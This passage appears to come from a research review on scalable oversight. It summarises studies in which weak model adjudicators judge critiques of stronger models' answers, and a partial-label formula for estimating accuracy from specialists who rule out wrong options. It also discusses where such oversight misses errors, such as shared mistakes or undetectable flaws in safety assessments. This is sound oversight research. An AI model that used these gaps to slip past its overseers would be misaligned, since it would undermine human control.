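Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with models, including weak ones, to imitate people overseeing superhuman systems. The rankings hardly changed, even when the adjudicator was GPT-3.5, which was by far the worst at answering the questions. This supports the view that ruling on one alleged error is easier than solving the problem. It is weaker evidence about superhuman mathematics, because qualified people could still settle these disputes, and a stable ranking doesn't show that every ruling was right.

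An answer can also survive because every critic missed its error. Marro and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing surviving answers to the same question. A model classified 4.2% of the pairs as incompatible, which means at least one answer in each was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. Marro and colleagues suggest that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. But two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so the low rate for frontier models could partly reflect shared errors.

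Marro and colleagues limit the method to domains where a wrong answer contains an error that someone can verify from a short excerpt. A flawed safety assessment may contain no such error, because each study in it can be sound on its own. A critic could still claim that two studies rely on the same assumption, and a person could check this by reading them. But that person would still have to make a fuzzy judgement about how doubtful the assumption is and how far to lower confidence in the assessment.

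### Experts who can only rule out some answers

Some questions cross so many specialities that no single expert can answer them, but each expert may still know that certain answers are wrong. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from experts' judgments that particular answers are wrong.

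Suppose each question has *K* options and a different specialist is responsible for each option. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is right. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. A model that answers correctly never picks the option the specialist ruled out, while a model that answers wrongly picks it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the rejected option, its accuracy is

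*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options and a *q* of 90%, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Partial labels contain less information than ordinary ones, so researchers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* of them to match the precision of one ordinary label, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 partial labels in this example, and 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

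Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease. Ordinary labels put the model's accuracy at 70.4%, partial labels at 68.8%, and a weighted combination of the two at 69.7%. The model did much worse on financial reports from 16 industries, where the figures were 21.7%, 26.6% and 22.6%. Partial labels also worked as feedback in an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents. However, Yin and colleagues generated the labels from existing answer keys, so the experiments don't show how reliable real specialists would be.

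The partial labels need to be very reliable because the formula multiplies their errors. If a model's true accuracy is 70% and 2% of the partial labels wrongly rule out the correct option, the estimated accuracy is about 66% with four options and about 50% with 16. Random mistakes like these could make a good technique look poor. If specialists instead made the same mistakes as the model, the estimate could be too high.

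The method could help with some questions in alignment research. If a model's honesty score suddenly drops, for instance, the cause might be a fault in the test, a change in the training data, a software bug or a real change in the model's behaviour, and a different specialist might be able to rule out each one. But somebody has to list the possible causes first. If the real cause isn't on the list, every specialist can correctly answer "no", and the formula will still produce an accuracy figure even though none of the options was right.
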